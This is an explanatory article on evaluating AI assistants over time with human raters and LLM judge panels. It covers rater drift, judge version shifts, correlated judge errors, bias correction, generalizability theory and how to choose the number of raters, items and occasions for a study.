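Background labels are rough substitutes for raters' experience and values. A person's country of residence may reflect a recent move, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that crowdworkers with several nationalities may report whichever earns them the most. They prefer to use country of birth or longest residence. Their "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines, and one quadrant can combine countries as different as those of Confucian Asia and Orthodox Europe. Earlier studies found that raters' moral values predict their safety judgements better than demographics do, but asking everyone about their values is expensive.

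The most serious danger in tracking a system over time is that the mix of raters recruited changes between waves. Suppose group A always calls 5% of an assistant's replies unsafe and group B always calls 15% unsafe.

| Wave | Share of raters from A | Share from B | Raw unsafe rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| September | 20% | 80% | 13% | 10% |

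The raw rate rises by three points although the assistant hasn't changed, which is roster bias at the level of groups. Rankings could shift similarly. If an operator had recruited mostly young Britons in one wave and mostly older ones in the next, Magistral Medium could have dropped several places even if the model hadn't changed.

Fixed quotas for each group prevent the problem. If the mix has already changed, the operator can calculate each group's result separately and combine them with the same weights every time, a method called *post-stratification*. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match the British and American censuses. An operator might instead weight results to match the system's users, who may be much younger than the general population.

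Weighting reduces precision. If the September wave has 20 raters from A and 80 from B, weighting the two groups equally gives a result about as precise as one from 64 evenly divided raters, provided opinions vary as much within A as within B. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics the operator recorded. If September's older raters have more experience with chatbots than March's older raters did, weighting by age will not remove that difference.

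Even perfect weights produce a single average. In the two-version example, equal weights give 10% for both versions, so an operator who publishes only the weighted figure would still miss the fall in one group and the rise in the other.

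## Can language models serve as the several observers?

Comparing groups of raters takes many people, and few operators can afford to recruit them every month. A panel of judge models is much cheaper. The operator writes a prompt that sets out the scale and the criteria, then sends it with each reply to several models, preferably from different companies. Each judge gives a score or picks the better of two replies, and a program takes the majority vote, the average or the median.

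Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested 49 models on emotional support. They obtained about 17,800 judged conversations for $541, or three cents each. micro1's human reviewers cost very roughly $15 a recording, although watching an interview takes longer than reading a chat.

At three cents a reply, an operator can afford to rescore every old reply each month along with the new ones. The judge model has no access to its earlier scores unless someone supplies them, and a program can remove dates and version names from the replies before scoring. An operator who stores a copy of the judge's weights can also use the same version years later, when human raters may have left or changed their minds.

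### Does a judge repeat its own scores?

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran each of three judges three times with the same material, prompts and settings. In SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with an article. In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. Alpha between a judge's own runs was often low.

| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
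|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. The models tested are fairly small by current standards, and newer judges may do better.

Switching off random word choice didn't make the judges more accurate. On SummaC, Qwen 3 scored 79.2% without randomness and averaged 79.4% with it. Taking the majority answer from three runs with randomness raised its accuracy to 80.6%, and the other two judges gained a little over two points the same way.

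On a hosted service, identical requests can return different answers. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a language model judge to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests to the same model name the next day. Agreement was 0.78, below the minimum of 0.99 they had set in advance. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 between days, so the judge's rankings had been varying all along and the model had not changed overnight. Median agreement for four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Running a model on their own server with software designed to prevent such variation helped only when the server had little traffic.

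Zhu and Zhang describe their task as a worst case. The candidates were often almost indistinguishable, and a ranking of ten changes if any two swap places. Other judges have been much more repeatable on other tasks, with weighted kappas of 0.86 to 0.93 when scoring research proposals. An operator therefore needs to measure repeatability with the judge and task they intend to use.

Running the same judge repeatedly also reduces only that judge's own noise. Huang and colleagues found that differences between judges were about 15 times as large as differences between two runs of their main judge. Running that judge again would have shown almost nothing about how much the scores depended on the choice of judge.

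### A new version is a new rater

Providers sometimes update a judge without changing its name. The new version may be stricter or more lenient, so comparing scores from before and after the update poses the same problem as comparing scores from two people who never rated the same replies.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, isolated this effect with 348 saved proposals for machine-learning research. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same proposals with the same prompts. They describe a judge's score for an output x as

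s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) holds the judge's assessments of criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score. An update can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which changed.

| What changes | What happens to the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The constant, b | All shift in one direction, but the order stays the same | Convert old scores to the new scale |
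| The weights, w | Some outputs change places | Rescore the old outputs |
| The conversion, g, becomes flat | Nearly all outputs get the same score | Do not use the new judge for this task |

Qwen 3.6 scored the wider pool of proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so an operator who read only the comments would have missed the failure. The same version could still distinguish good computer code from bad when reviewing it.

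These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are always harsher. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on saved outputs before a new judge takes over. It checks whether the judge still gives varied scores, whether the ranking of outputs changes more than it does between repeated runs, and whether the average score has changed. The audit gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of judges, but it needs further testing because Zhang and Yang chose its thresholds after seeing much of their data.

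Anchor outputs, a fixed set of outputs with human labels, can reveal an unannounced update to the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitoring system that regularly sends these outputs to the judge. If their scores move by more than the judge's usual noise, the judge has changed.

But *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose agreement with people because it begins to receive different cases, even if neither the judge nor its prompt changes. Suppose the shop starts selling concert tickets, which customers can't return. A judge that has learned only the 30-day rule would mark correct replies about tickets as wrong. Its scores for the old anchors would stay the same, so the shop would also need human labels for some of the new cases to detect these errors.

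### Severity and the use of the scale

Language models differ greatly in how generously they score. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared them with people who rated answers to questions about global health. GPT-5's odds of giving a higher rating were 0.33 times those of the human evaluators, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 5.81 times as high. If people gave half the answers at least 4 out of 5, GPT-5 would give about 25% of them that rating or higher, and Gemini about 85%. Claude was closest to the human evaluators, with a ratio of 0.88, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish that they were equivalent.

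The statistical model that Sachdeva and Boudol used for hate-speech ratings can separate a rater's severity from other differences. On a scale calibrated with human ratings, all nine of their language models flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (r = 0.52). An operator who switched to a more capable judge might therefore see fewer flags even if the outputs had not changed.

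Small changes to a prompt can also change how severely a model rates. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give higher ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next higher category fell by almost half. Ratings also depended on whom a comment attacked, and all nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims.

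A separate analysis used the models' ratings to set the scale, without human calibration. On a well-functioning scale, each higher category requires a more hateful comment. The thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so as comments became more hateful, the most likely rating could jump from 2 to 4 without ever being 3. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758, even though its five categories weren't working as five steps. Merging categories can repair this, and the dataset's creators had already merged them for human ratings of the same three questions. The study covers comments written by people, so judges of AI outputs may behave differently.

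### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

If five judges make the same mistake, their majority vote will repeat it. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The error in the average of n judges has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If m judges were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

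m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Error correlation, r | Five judges are worth | Ten judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/r, so if r is 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth fewer than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy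 would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But an operator can identify the best judge only by checking several judges against people. Without that check, a panel is a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad one. Some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

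The size of the problem varies with the task and the judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent judges on one dataset, and 3.36 and 2.89 on two others. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of replies, an analyst who treats the 1,000 votes as independent will report too small a margin of error. The study's alternative is to treat each pair as one observation.

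*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested forecasts for panels made from repeated copies of one model. Forecasts that assumed the copies were independent were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while forecasts that included the correlation between copies were typically off by less than one.

Shared errors distort a trend less if they stay constant. If every judge overlooks the same 5% of faults each month, the panel can still detect a decline. But if a new version writes longer replies and every judge favours length, they will all report an improvement. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the operator more confident in a false result.

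Some biases are easy to test. Showing a judge each pair of replies in both orders reveals whether the order affects its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two replies swapped places.

### Own-family preference and older judges

Judges also tend to favour replies from models made by the same company. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did. Each family had only two models, and the average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so the study can't separate a judge's preference for its family from its preference for its own answers. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria in a smaller test,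 seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) removes self-preference by never letting a judge assess its own replies. It compares the support a model gets from a judge in its own family with the support it gets from other judges. A strong model would do well with both, so its quality doesn't distort the comparison. Every family tested showed a significant preference for models from its own family. Same-family replies were also more predictable to the judge, with each token (a word or part of one) about twice as probable on average. Familiarity may therefore contribute to the preference, but this doesn't prove it is the cause.

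If the shop replaces a Claude assistant with a GPT assistant and uses a GPT judge throughout, the score may rise even when customers get equally good replies, because the judge may favor its own company's models. Leaving both companies' models out of the panel avoids this, though the remaining judges may still share other preferences.

Judges may also resemble the models they assess because both come from the same period. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding judges from older cohorts, spread over 17 months. Correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 and varied with the judges' capability rather than their age. This is some evidence that the main results don't depend on recent models sharing a style. It doesn't rule out errors common to all the judges, and the researchers, who work for a company, had no dependable human standard to check the judges against.

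### Checking a judge against people

The *alternative annotator test* asks whether a judge could replace one member of a group of human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Several people and the judge label the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining people. If they tie, both get credit.
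3. For each item, the researcher subtracts the judge's credit from the person's. The judge wins if the average difference is significantly below ε, an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of items. Suppose a person gets credit on 85% of items and the judge on 80%, with ε = 0.15 and s = 0.6. With 200 items, t is about −2.4 and the judge wins. With 15 items, t is about −0.6, which is too close to zero to count as a win.

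A judge can fail this test even if its scores correlate well with people's. In *BenGER* (2026), a judge marked answers to German legal problems. On 15 answers written by language models, its marks correlated at 0.64 with the human average, but it won against none of the annotators. Its marks were off by an average of 13 points out of 100, and correlation doesn't penalise a steady offset. With so few answers, though, even a good judge might have failed.

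Passing the test shows only that a judge can stand in for someone from the group that took part. If everyone in the group shares a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot can still pass. The test also requires several people to label the same items, and many datasets lack such labels. For those datasets, *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead tests whether agreement with the judge is nearly as good as agreement among people.

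A related measure, *rater equivalence*, estimates how many people it would take to match a judge's accuracy in predicting another person's label. Suppose one person's label predicts another's 70% of the time, the majority label of three people does so 74% of the time, and that of five people 76%. A judge that is right 75% of the time is then equivalent to between three and five people on this task. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, but a judge still scores higher by matching typical opinions, including mistaken ones.

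Validation also needs to be repeated. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) followed human reviewers and an LLM judge for months and compared both with the same auditors' labels. The human reviewers' agreement with the audit rose by 0.11 to 0.16, and the judge improved too. Such improvement is also rater drift, so it can distort a measured trend. Which did better, the reviewers or the judge, varied with the quality being rated, the sample and the date. The study argues for keeping human reviewers, the judge and the audit.

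### Correcting a biased judge

With some human labels, an operator can correct a judge's results instead of replacing it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard correction for an imperfect test. If the judge passes a share p of all replies, the estimated share of good replies is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of good replies that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad replies that it fails.

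Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If the share of good replies falls from 80% to 60%, the share the judge passes falls from 78% to 66%, a drop of only 12 points. The correction recovers the full 20-point drop, but it also magnifies chance errors. The estimates of q₁ and q₀ add further error, so the margin of error has to include both sources.

The correction can go badly wrong if the judge's accuracy changes along with the system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using the same calibration for two models can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the share of good replies falls from 80% to 75%, but the new version's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge now fails only half of the bad replies and passes 80% of all replies. Applying the old q₀ of 0.7 gives an estimate of 83%, which makes a five-point decline look like a three-point improvement.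 A new sample of human labels for each version would prevent this.

Other methods correct for particular features of a reply. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compares a judge's confidence with people's choices in different groups of cases. If the judge is 80% confident in longer replies but people choose them 65% of the time, its confidence is 15 points too high. The method adjusts for position, length and model family together, and it also improved the judge's predictions on five sets of comparisons.

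However, longer replies may actually be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated a correction for length. In the basic simulation, the correction did more harm than good once the correlation between length and quality reached 0.50. When the judge's bias was weak, the threshold was only 0.22, because there was less bias to correct.

In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a team at the National University of Singapore tested judges on feedback about faulty computer programs. A correction based on five sets of human labels, which took about 200 hours to produce, reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel. The figures are the team's own, but they suggest people's time can be better spent calibrating judges than scoring everything themselves.

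### Which questions still need people?

For a plain fact, such as the number of days in the shop's returns period, a program or one judge given the correct answer is usually enough, and a large panel adds little. People still need to check that that answer remains correct and look at some of the failures.

Panels can also rate the overall quality of a text well. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, the median score of three judges correlated at 0.87 with experts' ratings of 80 summaries, while individual experts correlated at 0.82 on average with their colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors the judges, since a median of three scores is less noisy than one expert's score. The panel also barely distinguished coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency. Its rating of one quality correlated almost as strongly with the experts' ratings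 of the other qualities (0.85) as with their ratings of the same quality. The panel could probably detect a general decline in the summaries, but an operator would need people to determine whether the summaries had become inaccurate or merely awkward.

A language model judge needs separate checks on more specialised criteria. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* compared a judge with physicians on answers for rheumatology patients. Agreement was substantial on correctness and completeness but weak on whether answers followed medical guidelines. The judge also rated far fewer answers as ready for patients than either of two rheumatologists did. If the judge is always equally strict, it may still detect a change in readiness, but the operator shouldn't rely on the percentage it reports.

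Evidence is mixed on whether language models judge safety as people do. The rheumatology study found substantial agreement, but *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges and people differed most on safety. For most other measures in the voice study, the ratio between human and judge scores was stable, so a simple correction is possible. In the AI safety institutes' ten-language test, the judge missed more than half of the Japanese replies that people found unacceptable. People therefore need to review a sample of the replies that the judge approves, as well as those it rejects, especially if a missed fault could cause serious harm.

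Human anchors are hardest to establish for matters of taste or emotional support, because people disagree about what a good reply is. Judges can still find changes worth investigating. On a ten-point scale for knowing when not to give advice, Huang and colleagues' judges scored GPT-5 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, although the average across all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, which suggests that it had kept the ability. But on a separate set of conversations, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied scores better. The judges' scores are good reason to think that the advice changed between versions. To learn whether people who wanted support found GPT-5 less helpful, researchers would have to ask them.

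## How many raters, test items and occasions does a study need?

An operator that can pay for 200 ratings of each version of its assistant could have one person score 200 replies or four people score the same 50. It can use *generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, to predict how reliable each design would be before paying for it. The theory treats the raters, items and occasions in a study as samples from the many that the operator could have used.

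In a *generalizability study*, the researcher collects some ratings and estimates how much of the spread in scores comes from each source. A *decision study* then uses these estimates, called variance components, to predict the reliability of other designs. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, did both using the scores that two people and seven language models gave to 120 essays by learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall than the models' scores, and combining human and AI raters improved reliability.

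### Versions, raters and items

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the *generalizability coefficient* for models that several raters score on the same items. With versions in place of models, it is

G = V(version) / [V(version) + V(version × rater)/r + V(version × item)/i + V(residual)/(r × i)],

where r is the number of raters and i the number of items. The components are:

- V(version), the real differences between versions
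- V(version × rater), raters' disagreement about which versions are better
- V(version × item), the tendency of versions to do well on different items
- V(residual), everything else, including chance and scoring mistakes

Suppose these are 0.04, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.80. The table shows what different designs would achieve.

| Design | Ratings per version | Error from raters | Error from items | Residual error | G |
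|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 200 items | 200 | 0.0200 | 0.0005 | 0.0040 | 0.62 |
| Four raters, the same 50 items | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.78 |
| One rater, 2,000 items | 2,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.66 |
| Two raters, the same 50 items | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 | 0.67 |

With one rater, using ten times as many items raises G only from 0.62 to 0.66, because the error from the rater stays at 0.02. Suppose the September version is brisker than the March one, and the rater likes briskness more than most people do. Extra September replies will be brisk too, so adding them measures this rater's preference more precisely but doesn't bring it closer to other people's. Even with unlimited items, one rater's G cannot exceed 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or about 0.67, which two raters reach with 50 items.

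For a fixed total of N ratings per version, the best number of raters is √[N × V(version × rater) / V(version × item)]. Here that is √(200 × 0.02 / 0.10), or about six, but six raters would raise G only from 0.78 to 0.79.

The four raters would do slightly better still if each scored a different 50 items, with the same items for both versions. The study would then cover 200 items, and G would be 0.81. But each reply would have only one score, so the shop couldn't check whether its raters agreed or estimate the components for its next study. Having the raters score some of the same items is a reasonable compromise.

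All these figures assume the shop wants a result that would hold for other raters. If it only wants to know whether its manager prefers the new version, the manager's taste isn't an error, and more items do help. The formula also assumes raters err independently, so it overstates the value of a panel of judge models that share mistakes.

The formula leaves out severity because it cancels out when versions are compared, but severity matters when the operator compares an average with a fixed limit, such as the shop's 3.5. The error then also includes V(rater)/r and similar terms for the difficulty of the items. In *L2-Bench* (2026), teaching practitioners rated the items of a test for language models, and 27 to 33% of the variance came from severity. If scores have a total variance of 1 and severity accounts for 0.30 of it, severity will typically put one rater's average off by √0.30, or about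 0.55 points, and the average of four raters off by about 0.27.

### How small a change can the study detect?

G depends on V(version), which is hard to estimate from only two or three versions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore prefers the *minimum detectable difference*,

1.96 × √(2 × error variance),

where the error variance is the sum of the three error terms. In the shop's example, this is 0.43 points for one rater with 200 items and 0.29 for four raters with 50. A real change of exactly that size would be statistically significant only about half the time. To detect a change 80% of the time, the shop would need it to be about 1.4 times as large.

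Anand used 350,000 judgments from judge models to measure the limits of a single rater. Nine judges scored 42 systems' replies to three public tests on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited items, G would reach at most 0.60 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.79 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge would need 153 items to match two judges with 30 items.

The exact limits depend on which judges the researcher includes. Anand's panel contained a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. When he kept only the six current judges, the limit for MT-Bench rose to just under 0.80 and the limits for the other tests rose above 0.80. Adding items still could not raise any of these limits.

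Many published gains are smaller than such a study can reliably detect. With each test's usual number of items, Anand's minimum detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements he found in published papers was 0.28. Some of those improvements may still be real. A paper also needs less evidence to claim only a higher score from one named judge than to claim better replies.

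Changing the task can help more than adding raters. Using the test's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 from 18 to 3 on the same MT-Bench prompts. When judges compared two replies directly instead of scoring each one, a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so each comparison has to run in both orders. These results come from one researcher's preprint that used models as judges, and people may respond differently.

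### Should the operator buy more items or more raters per item?

Researchers often collect three to five ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by using simulations to study how many human labels it takes to show that one model matches people better than another does.

The study started with five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive comments (D3) and two questions about job-related tweets. For each set, it fitted a statistical model of how often people choose each label. The simulation then produced human labels, labels from model A that followed the same pattern as people's, and labels from model B with random noise added. It ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings, which ranged from 100 to 50,000 human labels in total and from 1 to 500 labels per item.

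The best split between items and ratings per item depended mainly on the metric used to compare the models with people. *Accuracy* compares only the most common label for each item. *Total variation* compares the share of answers that each label received, so it distinguishes an item on which people split 51 to 49 from one on which they agree. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that could show model A's advantage, and the best number of ratings per item at that total. In all these simulations, noise made up 30% of model B's answers.

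| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets. Each model gave as many answers per item as there were human raters, so adding raters also made the noisy model's most common label more dependable and narrowed the gap between the models. In one example with 2,500 ratings in total, A beat B in 86% of simulations with one rating for each of 2,500 items, but in 23% with 250 ratings for each of 10 items.

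In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that studies often need more than ten. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but for accuracy, fewer than three raters and more items mostly worked better in the simulations.

An operator shouldn't copy the larger numbers directly. The last row of the table has 240 ratings per item out of a total of 250, which allows only one item, and a single question can't show how an assistant treats customers in general. The real tweets had only five labels each, so the results for more than five come from the fitted model. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to collect new data to check their results. Their raters supplied the correct labels for a test, whereas the shop's raters score the replies of two versions.

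The simulation assumed that every rating was independent, as if a new person had labelled each item. In practice, one person labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowed for this by resampling real ratings. They needed 500 ratings to show a difference in accuracy on the toxic comments when they resampled item by item, but 2,500 when they kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had rated. Korn and Welty's figure of about 1,000 ratings for a well-planned study may therefore be too low when a few people do all the rating.

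### Repeated runs of the same question

A study with only one reply per item cannot separate variation between runs from a lasting difference on that item. Yet *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by Homan, Korn and colleagues, reports that estimates of a model's reliability usually rest on at most a few replies per item.

The number of runs needed varies widely. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Žatuchin (2026) studied which brands language models recommend. Five runs per question gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (confidence interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of a single question about gifts. The gift questions were so similar that chance variation obscured any differences between them.

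If C is the variance between questions and R is the variance between runs of one question, the reliability of n runs is C / (C + R/n). Reaching 0.80 therefore requires n = 4R/C, which is two runs if R is half of C and 20 if R is five times C. The first version of Žatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but he withdrew them after finding that the calculation had used synthetic data. He works for a company that sells such audits.

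An operator comparing two versions overall usually learns more from asking a new question than from repeating an old one. Both reduce the error from chance variation in the answers, but only a new question also reduces the error from the choice of questions. Repeating questions is worthwhile when the operator wants to know how steady the answers are or has only a few suitable questions.

A small pilot can show where the variation comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying in the pilot whatever will vary in real use, such as prompts and judges, and treating the result as a diagnosis rather than a fixed rule. The team also has to check that each repeat produces a new answer. In 99.8% of the cases Anand repeated, the service first returned a saved copy of the judge's earlier answer, which made the judges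 look perfectly consistent.

### Why two dates are not enough

A system's average can vary from day to day without any long-term change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed release of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no significant drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Together, the cycles moved the score by up to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale. Someone who tested the model once at a high point and once at a low point would have reported a change that didn't last.

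Ten answers is also a small sample. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the averages of two sets of ten answers would typically differ by about 0.12 by chance alone.

Some systems vary more from day to day than others. *GardenBench* (2026) tested models daily in the second half of August 2026. Claude Opus 5 was fairly steady, while two DeepSeek models varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but worse on 23 and 26 August, so their ranking depended on the day. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days and found fairly stable averages.

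Suppose the shop's average normally varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. Collecting more replies on one day can't remove this variation, just as adding more items can't remove the effect of one rater's taste. If the shop measures only once before an update and once after it, it also can't estimate how large the normal variation is. Measuring on more occasions averages out the variation and lets the shop estimate its size.

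| Occasions on each side of the update | Standard error of the change | Change needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

These figures assume the occasions vary independently. If a bad week tends to follow another bad week, the shop needs more occasions or longer gaps between them.

Testing on several occasions also helps to distinguish a sudden change from a trend. If the shop's averages are 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2 before the update and 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 after it, the mean has fallen by 0.3, but the scores were already falling at the same pace before the update, so the update probably didn't cause the decline. With only the last average before the update and the first one after it, the shop would have seen a fall of 0.1 and could not have known it was part of a trend.

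### A design for a small team

Suppose the shop expects a new version of its assistant in a few months and has two people who can score replies from 1 to 5.

1. Before anyone sees a score, the team writes down the change that would matter. The shop would act on a fall of half a point.
2. It picks 100 prompts at random from real customer questions and keeps them fixed. It saves every reply with the date, settings, system prompt and model name.
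3. It runs the prompts on three occasions before the update and three after. Each time it spreads the prompts over a full week, because GPT-4o's weekly averages in the physics study varied much less than its daily ones.
4. Someone who isn't scoring removes dates and version names from the replies and shuffles them.
5. Rater A scores every batch. Rater B scores the replies to 50 of the prompts, chosen at random and kept the same throughout.
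6. From the second occasion on, both raters also rescore 30 replies from the first batch, mixed in with the new ones, to reveal rater drift.
7. The team works out the change in each rater's scores, corrects it for drift and averages the two results. It judges significance by the variation between occasions, not by treating hundreds of ratings as independent. If A and B disagree about the direction of the change, a third person scores the replies before the shop acts.

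This takes about 1,200 ratings, or 20 hours at one minute each. With the components used earlier and normal variation of 0.1 between occasions, the team would detect a real half-point change about three times in four. The correction for drift adds some error, so the true detection rate would be a little lower. If a change of 0.2 points mattered, the shop would need more raters, because two people's tastes alone would produce an error of about 0.14 in the estimated change.

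The components used here are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate in a small study. Two raters and two versions provide almost no information about how much raters in general disagree over versions. A small team has to take that figure from a larger study or try several plausible values and check whether its plan still works with each. How often to repeat the whole exercise depends on how quickly the system changes.

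### What to cut first

When money is short, the team should cut prompts before raters. Suppose two raters each score 100 prompts for each version, which gives a G of 0.73. Halving the prompts or dropping one rater would save 100 ratings per version, but G would fall to 0.67 with half the prompts and to 0.58 with one rater.

Studies looking for rare faults are an important exception. If a serious fault affects 1% of replies, 100 prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one example, but 50 prompts have only a 39% chance. A team looking for such faults should keep all its prompts and have a program or a single person check most of the replies.

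If the shop can wait for its answer, it can also save work by postponing the scoring. Running the prompts and storing the replies on schedule costs very little, and the shop can't collect March's replies in September if the provider has withdrawn the old version. Both raters can then score everything at the end in random order. Any drift in their standards will affect old and new replies about equally, so the shop can skip the 300 rescored ratings. However, a decline could go unnoticed for months.

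If a study has to be made smaller, the number of occasions should be among the last things to cut. Using two occasions before the update and two after, instead of three and three, raises the change needed for significance from 0.23 to 0.43 points.
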